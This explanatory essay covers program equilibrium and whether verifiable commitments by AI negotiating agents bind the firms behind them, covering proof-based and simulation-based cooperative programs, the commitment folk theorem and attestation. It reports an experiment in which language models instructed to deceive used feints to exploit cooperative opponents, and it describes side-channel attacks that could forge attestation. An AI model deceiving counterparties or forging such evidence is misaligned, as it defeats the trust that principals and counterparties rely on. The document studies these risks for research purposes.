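# Whether an AI agent's commitments bind its principal when agents verify each other's code

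## What it would mean for an agent's promise to bind its principal

People and companies increasingly hand tasks such as buying, booking and negotiating to software agents. Unlike human negotiators, two such agents can in principle read each other's source code before deciding how to act. An agent can then promise "I will cooperate if I can verify that you will", and the other agent can check that promise against the code that will carry it out. Economists and computer scientists have studied such promises since the 1980s, but most of their models treat the agent and its principal, the party it acts for, as a single player. In practice the principal is a person, firm or state that is outside the code and has other means of acting, so a promise that constrains the agent may not constrain the principal.

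### A data-sharing deal

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each hold data that would improve the other's product, and each sends a software agent to settle whether they will share. If both share, each firm gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one shares, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

| Payoffs (Alder, Birch) | Birch shares | Birch withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Alder shares | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
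| Alder withholds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which two parties would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to. Sharing counts as cooperating and withholding as defecting. The payoffs are the traditional ones, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses them in experiments with large language models.

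Suppose first that Alder and Birch decide for themselves, without agents. If Birch shares, Alder gets 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing. If Birch withholds, Alder gets 1 by withholding and 0 by sharing. So Alder withholds, no matter what it expects Birch to do. Birch reasons the same way, so each gets 1, though each would have got 3 if both had shared.

Better communication does not reduce either firm's incentive to defect, because both already know everything about the game, as Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). Economists call a bare promise to share "cheap talk", because Alder loses nothing by making or breaking it. According to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), the problem is particularly bad for AI agents because anyone can start and terminate them at will, so they may lack the stable reputation that keeps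 people honest over repeated dealings.

An unbreakable promise from Alder to share no matter what wouldn't help either, because Birch would take the data without sharing its own and collect 5. A conditional commitment does work. If Alder commits to share if and only if Birch shares, Birch gets 3 if it shares and 1 if it doesn't, so it prefers to share. But this depends on Birch having good reason to believe the commitment, which it might get from reading Alder's code.

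### Program games and bargaining agents

The formal version of this idea is the program game. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other programs as input and then picks an action for its player. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player can gain by switching programs while the others keep theirs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit the concept to a 1988 paper by Howard and its further formalisation to Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004).

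In Tennenholtz's example, which resembles the data-sharing deal, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. He proved that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium even if they play only once. The simplest program that achieves this compares the two programs' texts and cooperates only if they match. Against that program, Birch gets 3 by submitting the same text and at most 1 by submitting anything else.

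In this definition, a player influences the outcome only by choosing a program. Once Alder has submitted its code, it has nothing left to do, because the program's output is Alder's action. Tennenholtz uses "players" and "programmers" interchangeably, which does not affect the mathematics. He also remarks that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to execute the actions they select. This is a technicality for his theorems, but it is most of the problem for Birch, because even if Alder's program returns "share", somebody at Alder still has to leave the database open.

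Later papers separate the layers more explicitly. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a game between agents and a higher-level game between their designers, in which each designer's move is to choose an agent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) suggests that program games could model principals designing AI agents, the AI agents themselves, or smart contracts (blockchain programs that carry out the terms of an agreement automatically). These cases differ in how far the program's output determines what happens. A smart contract that already holds the asset can transfer it immediately, while a firm's negotiating agent usually depends on the firm to carry out the agreement.

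The question of whether a delegate can commit its sender long predates program games. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and he listed using a bargaining agent as one way to do it. The sender can give the agent instructions that the other side can see and that are hard or impossible to change, or can use an agent with its own incentives. For example, a motorist's insurer can threaten to go to court more convincingly than the motorist can, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

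*Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* notes that economists who followed Schelling studied how a contract between principal and delegate affects a third party. The larger principal-agent literature concentrated on whether the delegate serves the principal well. Birch's concern is the same as Schelling's. Birch needs to know whether Alder has bound itself, and it matters little to Birch whether the agent serves Alder well.

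### Who stands behind the agent

A principal is the person, firm, state or AI system on whose behalf an agent acts. In the data-sharing deal, Alder is a principal, and the agent it sends is its delegate. Alder's counterparty is Birch together with Birch's delegate. The builder is whoever made the agent. Program games have no separate builder, since the player writes the program, but real firms often deploy agents they did not build.

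*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) distinguishes a person who delegates to their own assistant from a client who hires an agent that another company provides. Hiring adds a possible conflict of interest. In the paper's example, a shopping agent favours its provider's products over better alternatives, and the client cannot inspect how it chooses.

A separate builder also makes it harder for the counterparty to rely on an agent's promise. Suppose Alder rents its agent from a model developer, so that the developer controls the model and Alder controls the instructions. The developer could release an update that changes how the agent behaves without Alder wanting or noticing the change. Alder could also rewrite the instructions without telling the developer. Either change could undo a promise that Birch had checked, and Birch has an agreement only with Alder.

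*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. It is hard to transfer all three to a software agent. Alder can give its agent the authority to settle the deal, but the law does not generally recognise such an agent as a person that must answer for a breach, as Ciliberto and colleagues note, even if the people or companies behind it remain liable. If something goes wrong, Birch has to hold Alder or the builder responsible instead of the agent.

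### Three senses of "bind"

A promise can bind Alder in the sense that Alder *cannot* do otherwise. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "hard" pruning of the available actions, as when an invading army burns its own boats. Schelling imagines a house buyer's agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The equivalent here would be a machine that holds Alder's data and releases it the moment Birch's data arrives, with nobody at Alder able to stop it.

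A binding promise can also mean that Alder *loses* by breaking it. Alder still has the option, but a penalty makes it unattractive. Dafoe and colleagues call this a "soft" commitment. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet with a third party to pay no more than $16,000 or forfeit $5,000. Any price above $16,000 now leaves the buyer more than $1,000 worse off than walking away, so the refusal to go higher is sincere. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* builds a model of bargaining on the idea that the power to commit comes from the loss a party would suffer by conceding. In the data-sharing deal, if Birch shares, Alder gains 2 by cheating (5 instead of 3), so any certain forfeit above 2 removes the temptation. If Birch's data became much more valuable, the same forfeit might no longer be enough.

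In the lawyer's sense, being bound means that Alder owes Birch performance or compensation. Alder may still be able to break its word, and may even profit from doing so, but Birch then has a claim against it. Whether that claim deters Alder depends on how likely Birch is to collect. If Alder withholds after Birch has shared, Birch ends up 3 short of what it was promised. Full compensation would cut Alder's gain from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would have earned honestly. But if Birch's chance of collecting is below two-thirds, Alder gains more on average by cheating. Compensation also cannot undo every harm, as Ciliberto and colleagues point out. For example, it cannot make leaked data confidential again.

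A delegate whose code nobody can alter is bound in the strongest of these senses, because it can only do what its code makes it do. That does not mean its promise binds Alder in any of them.

An agent can also bind itself without being believed. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on cooperation and conflict between AI systems uses "credibility" for whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* defines commitment ability as the ability to make others' picture of one's future behaviour match one's own. That is broader than the ordinary meaning, but it captures Schelling's insistence that an agent gives up flexibility for nothing if the other side cannot see its commitment.

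### From the agent's promise to the firm's conduct

Birch can treat the agent's promise as binding on Alder only if four conditions hold. The program Alder shows must be the program that runs, and Birch must be able to establish how it behaves. Alder must also be unable to change the program afterwards or bypass it by acting through other means.

Theory usually assumes that the program shown is the program running. The results of Critch and colleagues hold where each side has full visibility into the other's "true operating procedures", meaning the ones it actually runs. Alder could hand over a cooperative program for inspection and run a different one. The usual technical remedy is attestation, which is cryptographic evidence, usually from hardware, of which software is running on a machine. Ciliberto and colleagues rely on it in their proposal, where both parties check the sandbox that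 will contain a hired agent before they sign anything.

Even with the right code, Birch may not know what the program will do. A few lines of Python are easy to follow, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner get around this by having language models write short programs that play on the models' behalf. The opponent can read the program, though not the model that wrote it. The promise is therefore readable, but it covers only the moves the program makes.

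An agent's commitment is also weaker because its principal may be able to change its instructions after they have been checked. Schelling's principal could send a messenger with a fixed offer, then put enough distance between them that no new orders could arrive before the deadline. Software has no such distance built in. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an artificial agent as "not fixed at the moment of delegation", and Alder might send new instructions seconds after Birch has finished checking the old ones. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, players see their payoffs after each round and can submit new code for the next, so a program commits its player for only one round.

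Suppose that Alder's agent is exactly the program Birch inspected and understood, that nobody has changed it since, and that it shares the data as promised. Alder's engineers may still have removed the useful columns the week before, or a second Alder agent that Birch never saw may be using Birch's data to poach its customers. Either would be a side action, something the principal does outside the delegate whose code was open to inspection, so Birch could not discover it by reading the agent's code more carefully. Leskelä raises a similar worry about AI systems that rebuild themselves to be readable: it would take substantial resources to make sure that such a system had not secretly changed something relevant in its surroundings before rebuilding itself.

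One broken link is enough to spoil the promise, so the doubts compound. How much doubt Birch can tolerate depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that Alder really does share if Birch shares, and assume that Alder withholds whenever a link fails. Sharing then earns Birch 3*p* on average and withholding earns it 1, so Birch should share if *p* is above one-third. Four independent links that each hold with probability 0.9 give about 0.66, which is plenty. At 0.75 each they give about 0.32, which is just short. The threshold also rises with the damage from betrayal. If being cheated left Birch with a loss of 5 instead of 0, *p* would have to exceed three-quarters, and even the 0.9 links would not do. (Real links are unlikely to be independent, so the figures are only a guide to how quickly small doubts add up.)

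Where a link is weak, an asset or a legal duty can substitute for it. Reputation is one such asset, which Dafoe and colleagues describe as collateral that a party puts up for its good behaviour. Money in escrow is another. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent and places €300 with the sandbox, which releases the money to the agency once its agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa granted. The family, as principal, is bound in the sense that it cannot stop the payment, but only for the €300.

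It also matters who would receive a forfeit. Schelling noticed that the seller of the house could offer the third party in the bet a modest sum to release the buyer. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so it gains by accepting. Alder could try the same thing. If Alder has promised a third party 3 if it cheats Birch, it can offer that party 0.5 for a release, threatening not to cheat otherwise, and then cheat and end up with 4.5. A forfeit payable to Birch is safer, because Birch would want at least 3 to waive it and Alder has only 2 to gain.

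## How programs that read each other's code commit to cooperate

To define a program game exactly, take the data-sharing deal and call Alder's program *A* and Birch's program *B*. Running *A* with the text of *B* as its input gives Alder's action, written *A*(*B*), and running *B* on the text of *A* gives Birch's action, *B*(*A*). Alder's payoff from the two programs is whatever the payoff table gives it for those two actions:

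*U*(*A*, *B*) = *u*(*A*(*B*), *B*(*A*))

The pair is a program equilibrium if Alder has no other program *A′* for which *U*(*A′*, *B*) is higher than *U*(*A*, *B*), and the same holds for Birch. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the game this way and also requires every permitted program to finish running against every other one and output an action.

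When Alder swaps *A* for *A′*, both actions in the formula can change. Alder's action becomes *A′*(*B*), and Birch's becomes *B*(*A′*), because Birch's program reads the new text. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, withholding is the better choice because Birch's action stays the same when Alder switches to it. All the new equilibria, including the cooperative ones, come from this difference. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, though, because mutual withholding is still an equilibrium. If both firms submit a program that ignores its input and withholds, neither gains by changing.

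### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The text-matching program in Tennenholtz's paper is only a few lines long:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's text is identical to this text:
        share
    otherwise:
        withhold
```

McAfee described CliqueBot in 1984, twenty years before Tennenholtz did. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gave it that name. To compare another program's source code with its own, CliqueBot needs access to its own code. Either the computer supplies a copy, or the programmer uses quining, a trick that lets a program reconstruct its own source code.

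CliqueBot is safe because it never shares with a program that withholds, but it is brittle. If Birch's engineer writes the same program but names one variable differently, the texts don't match, so both programs withhold and each firm gets 1. Alder could give its program a list of acceptable texts, but someone would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it, and Birch's list would have to include Alder's program too. Barasz and colleagues object that this takes the set of cooperators as given, when the program should be able to work out for itself which programs to cooperate with.

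The brittleness matters less if the principals can talk first. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with many contracts to choose from. A deal takes effect only if both sign the same one. If they couldn't communicate, they would probably pick different contracts, but a short conversation lets them settle on one, even though nothing they say is binding. Alder and Birch could similarly agree on the text of a program and both submit it. Agents that meet without preparation can't do this, and most work since 2004 has been about them.

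### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. The obvious way is to run the other program and copy its action. But if both firms submit such a program, Alder's runs Birch's, which runs Alder's, and so on forever.

Proofs offer a way out. A program is a mathematical object, so "*B* shares when it faces *A*" is a mathematical statement, and *A* can look for a proof of it. Critch and colleagues call the resulting program DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It has a limit *k* on the length of the proofs it considers:

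```
DUPOC(k), given the opponent's text:
    for each string of at most k characters:
        if the string is a valid proof that
        the opponent shares with DUPOC(k):
            share, and stop
    if no string was such a proof:
        withhold
```

The limit on proof length must be high. Ten characters are too few to prove that a program whose only instruction is to withhold will withhold. Critch and colleagues note that a billion characters, or around 200,000 pages, are ample for that proof. They chose this kind of search because it is easy to reason about, though nobody would run it in practice. The results below are theorems about what the program would output.

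DUPOC shares only if it finds a proof that the opponent shares. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the opponent will then share too, so DUPOC can't be exploited and Alder never ends up with 0.

The outcome is much less clear when two copies of DUPOC meet. Alder's copy shares only if it finds a proof that Birch's shares, and Birch's shares only if it finds a proof that Alder's does. Each proof therefore seems to require the other first. The code is consistent with both copies sharing and, apparently, with both withholding.

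Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, settles the question. It applies to proof systems such as Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Such a system can also express statements about programs and its own proofs, because both can be encoded as numbers. The theorem is that, for any statement *P*, if the system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself.

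This is odder than it looks. One might expect a system to prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" for every *P*, since that only amounts to trusting its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only for statements that it can prove anyway. The argument uses a self-referring sentence *L*, which reads "if *L* has a proof, then *P*":

- Suppose *L* has a proof. Then the system can also prove that *L* has a proof, and combining that with *L* gives a proof of *P*.
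- By assumption, the system has already established that if *P* has a proof, *P* is true. So if *L* has a proof, *P* is true.
- But that is exactly what *L* states, so the system has just proved *L*.
- Since *L* has a proof, *P* follows.

Now let *P* be "DUPOC shares with DUPOC". If *P* has a short enough proof, DUPOC will find it and share, which makes *P* true. The proof system can establish this from the code. It can therefore prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", and by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*. Both programs search for that proof, find it and share, so each firm gets 3. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a version for limited lengths exists, and Critch and colleagues show that the two programs cooperate whenever *k* is large enough.

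The argument also works when the two programs have different code. Let *P* be "Alder's program shares" and *Q* be "Birch's program shares". A proof of *P* makes Birch's program share, and a proof of *Q* makes Alder's share. So if "*P* and *Q*" has a proof, it is true, and Löb's theorem applies as before. Barasz and colleagues, who call their version FairBot, point out that the programs can be written in different programming languages and use somewhat different proof systems.

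The pair is also an equilibrium. Against DUPOC, Birch gets 3 if its program provably shares, and at most 1 otherwise. If Birch's program shares but is too convoluted for a proof of this to fit within *k* characters, DUPOC withholds and Birch gets 0. Birch therefore has a reason to submit a program that is easy to analyse as well as cooperative.

A principal might still find fault with DUPOC because it shares with a program that shares unconditionally. Alder gets 3 from such an opponent and could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious defect and offer PrudentBot, which also demands a proof that the opponent would withhold from a program that always withholds. An unconditional sharer fails that test, so PrudentBot takes the 5. It still cooperates with itself and with FairBot. (The extra check needs a slightly stronger proof system, because Peano Arithmetic can't prove that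 its own searches will come up empty.)

### Cooperating after a simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, rescues the simpler idea of running the other program. His program sometimes skips the simulation:

```
given the opponent's text:
    with probability e:
        share
    otherwise:
        run the opponent's program on this program's text
        and do whatever it does
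```

If both firms submit this program, each run may start another, but every run has a chance *e* of sharing and ending the chain. Eventually one does, and each earlier run copies the action of the run it started, so both firms always share. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, except that this program copies a move the opponent makes in a simulation.

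Unlike DUPOC, this program can be exploited, because it shares with probability *e* whatever the opponent does. So *e* must be small enough that an opponent gains nothing by exploiting it. Suppose Alder submits this program and Birch submits one that always withholds. Birch gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4*e*. If *e* is at most 1/2, this is no more than the 3 Birch would get by sharing honestly.

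A program that withholds only some of the time is harder to deter. Suppose Birch's program withholds with probability *p* each time it runs. Alder's program doesn't see the run that counts. It sees a separate run with its own roll of the dice, so Birch may withhold in earnest after sharing in the simulation. Alder withholds with probability (1 − *e*)*p*, and Birch's average payoff works out to

3 + (3*e* − 1)*p* − (1 − *e*)*p*²

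When *p* is small, the last term hardly matters. By withholding, Birch gains 2 (5 instead of 3) with probability *p* and loses 3 (0 instead of 3) with probability (1 − *e*)*p*, when Alder's program copies a simulated betrayal. The gain outweighs the loss if *e* is above 1/3. If *e* is at most 1/3, the expression is never above 3, so no value of *p* helps Birch. This result covers every program Birch could submit, because each one withholds against Alder's program with some probability *p*.

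| Chance *e* of sharing outright | Average number of runs in the chain if both use the program | Birch's payoff if it always withholds | Birch's best payoff from any program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 3 (always share) |
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 (always share) |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.60 | 3.02 (withhold 1 time in 6) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.00 | 3.13 (withhold half the time) |

A smaller *e* is safer but requires more computation. The limit also depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a dilemma in which cheating a cooperator yields a payoff of 4 instead of 5, and the limit there is 2/3 for both kinds of defector. Anyone using the program for the data-sharing deal would have to lower *e*, and lower it again if the data became more tempting.

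The same note shows that programs of different designs can cooperate. If Alder's engineers choose DUPOC, which relies on proofs, and Birch's choose Oesterheld's program, which relies on simulations, the two programs both share. Oesterheld's program shares whenever it sees DUPOC share, and DUPOC shares if it finds a proof that Oesterheld's program will. Such a proof would therefore lead both to share, so Löb's theorem applies just as it did for two copies of DUPOC. PrudentBot needs a small change, because the simulating program occasionally shares even with a program that always withholds. PrudentBot has to accept an opponent that withholds from such a program with high probability, instead of requiring certainty. CliqueBot isn't compatible with any of these programs.

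Simulation is harder with three or more players. In a three-player game, a program may simulate two opponents, each of which may simulate two more, so each run starts 2 − 2*e* new simulations on average. If *e* is below 1/2, the number of simulations tends to grow without end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. They prove that without this shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every equilibrium that text-matching programs can.

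### Which deals can be equilibria

So far the programs have supported one deal, in which both firms share. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support many others, and Kalai and colleagues extended the result to what they call the commitment folk theorem. (Game theorists use "folk theorem" for a family of results about repeated games that many people knew before anyone published them.)

Kalai and colleagues replace programs with "commitment devices". A commitment device is anything that picks an action for its owner in response to the device the other player has chosen, so it could be a program, a lawyer or a newspaper advertisement. It has to respond to the other device rather than to the action that device picks, because commitments that respond to actions may contradict each other. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices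 satisfies both advertisements.

A pair of payoffs is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the other player tried to minimize its payoff. In the data-sharing deal, that minimum is 1 for each firm. The theorem is that every finite two-player game has a set of devices with which every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs results from some equilibrium. The devices are voluntary, meaning each player can also play the original game without committing to anything.

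Feasible payoffs include averages over a joint lottery, which Tennenholtz's version leaves out. In one of the paper's examples, two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both give way, each gets 0. Tossing a coin for the 10 would give each an average of 5. If they randomise separately, they sometimes both fight or both give way, and the best they can average is 3⅛ each.

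The proof shows how to hold the lottery without a referee. Each player submits a joint plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result as the lottery draw. As long as one player picks its number at random, the other can't influence the draw. If the plans differ, both players take their fallback actions, each chosen to hold the other player to its minimum. In this example the fallback is to fight, so a player who tries for a better plan gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5.

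The theorem allows unfair deals. In one equilibrium of the data-sharing deal, Birch always shares while Alder shares half the time, so Alder averages 4 and Birch 1.5. Birch accepts this because refusing would leave it with 1. The theorem shows that commitments could support a good deal, but the parties still have to agree on one, and the side with the stronger bargaining position may well get most of the gains. Kalai and colleagues also stress that their devices are mathematical constructs, and they leave it to others to find out which could exist in real life.

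### Checking the outcomes by machine

Even when two programs are only a few lines long, it can be hard to predict how they will behave towards each other. CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses the actions in DUPOC, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more generous than DUPOC. This follows from the same argument from Löb's theorem, with cooperation and defection swapped.

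Critch and colleagues listed DUPOC's behavior against CUPOD as an open problem, and several years later Duclaux and colleagues solved it for a specific proof system. Swapping "share" and "withhold" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. Neither the programs nor the proof system refers to payoffs, so the two actions differ only in name, and swapping them in any proof gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC and CUPOD must therefore take opposite actions toward each other. DUPOC never shares with a program that withholds, so DUPOC withholds and CUPOD shares. In the data-sharing deal, the firm that sent CUPOD gets 0 and the other gets 5.

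Arguments like this are easy to get wrong, and the paper refutes one of the examples that Critch and colleagues gave. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the approximately 159,000 lines, but this doesn't make the results less reliable, because the checker accepts only valid proofs.

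They then let two players choose from eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and some that share or withhold unconditionally. The payoffs differed slightly from those of the data-sharing deal. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other got −1. They found three groups of equilibria. In one group both players always cooperate, and in another both always defect. The third is a mixture that gives each player 1.5 on average. DUPOC is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each player chooses it with probability at least 1/9.

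To see which equilibrium a population would reach, the researchers simulated a process in which programs that earn more than average become more common. A few of the pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic, which is whether a proof that a search has failed can be as short as the search's own limit. The main analysis assumes that it can't, and every simulated population became fully cooperative. On the opposite assumption, 95.9% did. The researchers chose the eight programs themselves. They got similar results with three other collections, but a firm with money at stake might write a program that is in none of these collections.

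### Language models as programmers

No one will use DUPOC to negotiate a data-sharing deal, but a language model could plausibly write a program for its principal and read the other side's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested both skills on models available in 2025.

To test how well language models read code, the researchers used 239 Python strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict from the code whether a strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. It was still right 84.2% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognising famous strategies by name. Some models did far worse when they had to answer without reasoning first. Mistral Small scored 40.2% without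 reasoning, which is worse than random guessing, and 79.7% with step-by-step reasoning. Strategies that used randomness were harder to classify.

These scores may overstate how well the models judge commitments. The 239 strategies came from a public library, and their authors weren't trying to mislead a reader. The question was also easier than Birch's, because Birch needs to know how Alder's program will treat Birch's own program, not just whether it cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

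To study how models write such programs, the researchers had copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight model, play each other over ten rounds of programming. In each round, both copies wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Each copy could study its opponent's last program before writing its next one. The researchers told some copies just to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid taking coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of that player's colour.

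All three types did best against the cooperative type. The deceptive type took some advantage of the cooperative type but didn't do much better than its opponents overall, despite being the only one to use feints often. When the researchers simulated competition between the types, the pure payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

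The experiment is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it might appear. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which respond to the opponent's past moves and don't need to read its code. Game theorists have long known that players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation. The theory's distinctive claim is that reading code allows cooperation in a single meeting, and the experiment didn't test that in isolation. It also included no formal proofs, so the players had nothing like DUPOC's guarantee.

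### How the model binds the principal

All the theorems in this section assume, as Tennenholtz's definition does, that a program's output is its player's action. Submission is therefore *complete*, because Alder does nothing else in the game, and *irrevocable*, because the text that Birch's program reads also produces Alder's action. The model assumes, without proof, that Alder will honour its program's output.

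Suppose both firms have submitted DUPOC and Birch's copy has found its proof and returned "share". If Alder could now replace its program, Birch's action would no longer depend on Alder's choice. Alder would get 5 by withholding and 3 by sharing, as in the game without programs, so it would withhold. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the pure-strategy equilibria lead to the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the data-sharing deal, this means both firms withhold.

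Completeness matters just as much, because DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation covers only what the programs return. DUPOC never returns "share" against a program that returns "withhold". But if Alder's program returns "share" and Alder's engineers then lock the database, Birch gets 0 even though the guarantee has held.

Kalai and colleagues make the same assumption when the devices are people. In another of their examples, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Both hire flexible lawyers and reach a settlement. The table of outcomes has no entry for a spouse who hires a flexible lawyer, waits for the other side to soften, and then fires the lawyer and sues. The devices are voluntary only in the sense that nobody has to pick one, because a player who has picked one has no further moves.

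Kalai and colleagues describe a delegate as a commitment device when it carries an "irreversible instruction" from its principal. They end by asking what would happen if devices only narrowed their owners' options and left "the real players" to finish the game. They suggest that a full theory would have to cover such devices, as well as commitments that the other side can only partly observe.

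## What a counterparty can verify about an agent whose internals are unknown

CliqueBot and DUPOC are a few lines long, and a reader who knows some logic can work out what they will do. Alder is more likely to send a language model, which is a large neural network, with instructions and a set of tools. Birch may get no access to the network, and even with all the files it could learn little about what the agent will do.

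### Why a neural network's code reveals so little

The code that runs a neural network is short and generic. It turns the input into numbers, combines them with other numbers called weights, and turns the result into a reply. An honest negotiating agent and a dishonest one could use the same code and differ only in their weights, of which a large model has billions. Training, rather than a programmer, set those weights by adjusting them little by little until the outputs were good, and no single weight stands for "share if Birch shares".

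The agent's behaviour also depends on the network's input. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that a language model receives its tool definitions and its user's messages as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. A sentence in Alder's private instructions could therefore change the agent's conduct as much as new weights could, so Birch would have to inspect both the instructions and the weights.

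Size is only part of the difficulty. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but Leskelä notes that most of the worm's workings remain unexplained after years of effort to emulate it.

Leskelä argues that advanced AI systems may be no more credible to each other than people are. AI progress has come mostly from training in large and complex environments, which could produce systems as messy as human brains. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would have elegant designs that another intelligent system could read. AI systems might even be worse than people at judging each other's honesty, because humans share an evolutionary history and are adapted to social life, while two AI systems trained by different methods may have very little in common. Greater intelligence would not necessarily make them more credible to each other, since a system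 that is better at reading others may face one that is better at hiding its intentions.

Leskelä considers several ways around this, including a modular design. The system would consist of separate parts, each small enough to understand, and a counterparty would examine the parts that handle agreements. She doubts that a capable system would divide so cleanly. The other parts could also use an honest-looking module dishonestly, and the human brain is probably quite modular but still not easy to read.

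The parties could also build a trusted arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than any of them, which would examine each party and report whether it intends to keep its commitments. If they build it together and monitor each other's work, none of them can easily bias it. But nobody knows how much more powerful it would have to be. Leskelä expects that it would have to rely partly on a party's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour. The arbitrator would also have to keep growing as the parties improved, and it is worthwhile only if the agreements it makes possible are worth more than the resources needed to build and run it.

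Chains of trust might make verification easier. Suppose system A can read system B because they share many components, and B trusts system C because they have a long history together. A and C can then verify their agreement through B. This works only where such links exist and B is honest with both sides. Leskelä admits that the step from her sketch to a practical scheme is uncertain.

A simple machine can also make the commitment in place of a complicated agent. Leskelä's example is the automatic systems that the Soviet Union presumably built to launch a nuclear response based on sensor readings, with little human involvement. A simple mechanism is easy to inspect, but it can't represent most interesting contracts, and whoever sets it up may be able to arrange its surroundings so that it never triggers.

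Sending a delegate doesn't solve the problem by itself, because if Alder's agent is as complex as Alder, it may be just as hard to read. Leskelä suggests training a delegate for a single negotiation while the other side watches. But carrying out the agreement would probably require a more general agent, whose training the other side hasn't seen.

An agent's opacity may hinder extortion more than trade, because verifying a commitment usually takes some work from both sides, and the target of a threat can refuse to do its share. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic mechanisms, which are well suited to threats.

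### Checking which program is running

Birch can identify a program without understanding it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two different files with the same hash. If Alder publishes the hash of its model, Birch can confirm that a file it has tested is the one Alder named, but not that Alder is running that file.

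Attestation is meant to close this gap. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. The hardware records which software it has loaded and signs that record, which Birch can check remotely. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a finding that running a language model this way on NVIDIA's Hopper chips reduces performance by at most 7%.

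Schlegel and Sun list attacks that can extract secrets despite the seal by timing the processor's memory cache, by exploiting calculations it performs in advance on a guess, or by watching which parts of memory it uses. If Alder extracted the key that signs the statements, it could forge those statements. Alder may own the machine, which would give it plenty of opportunity to try.

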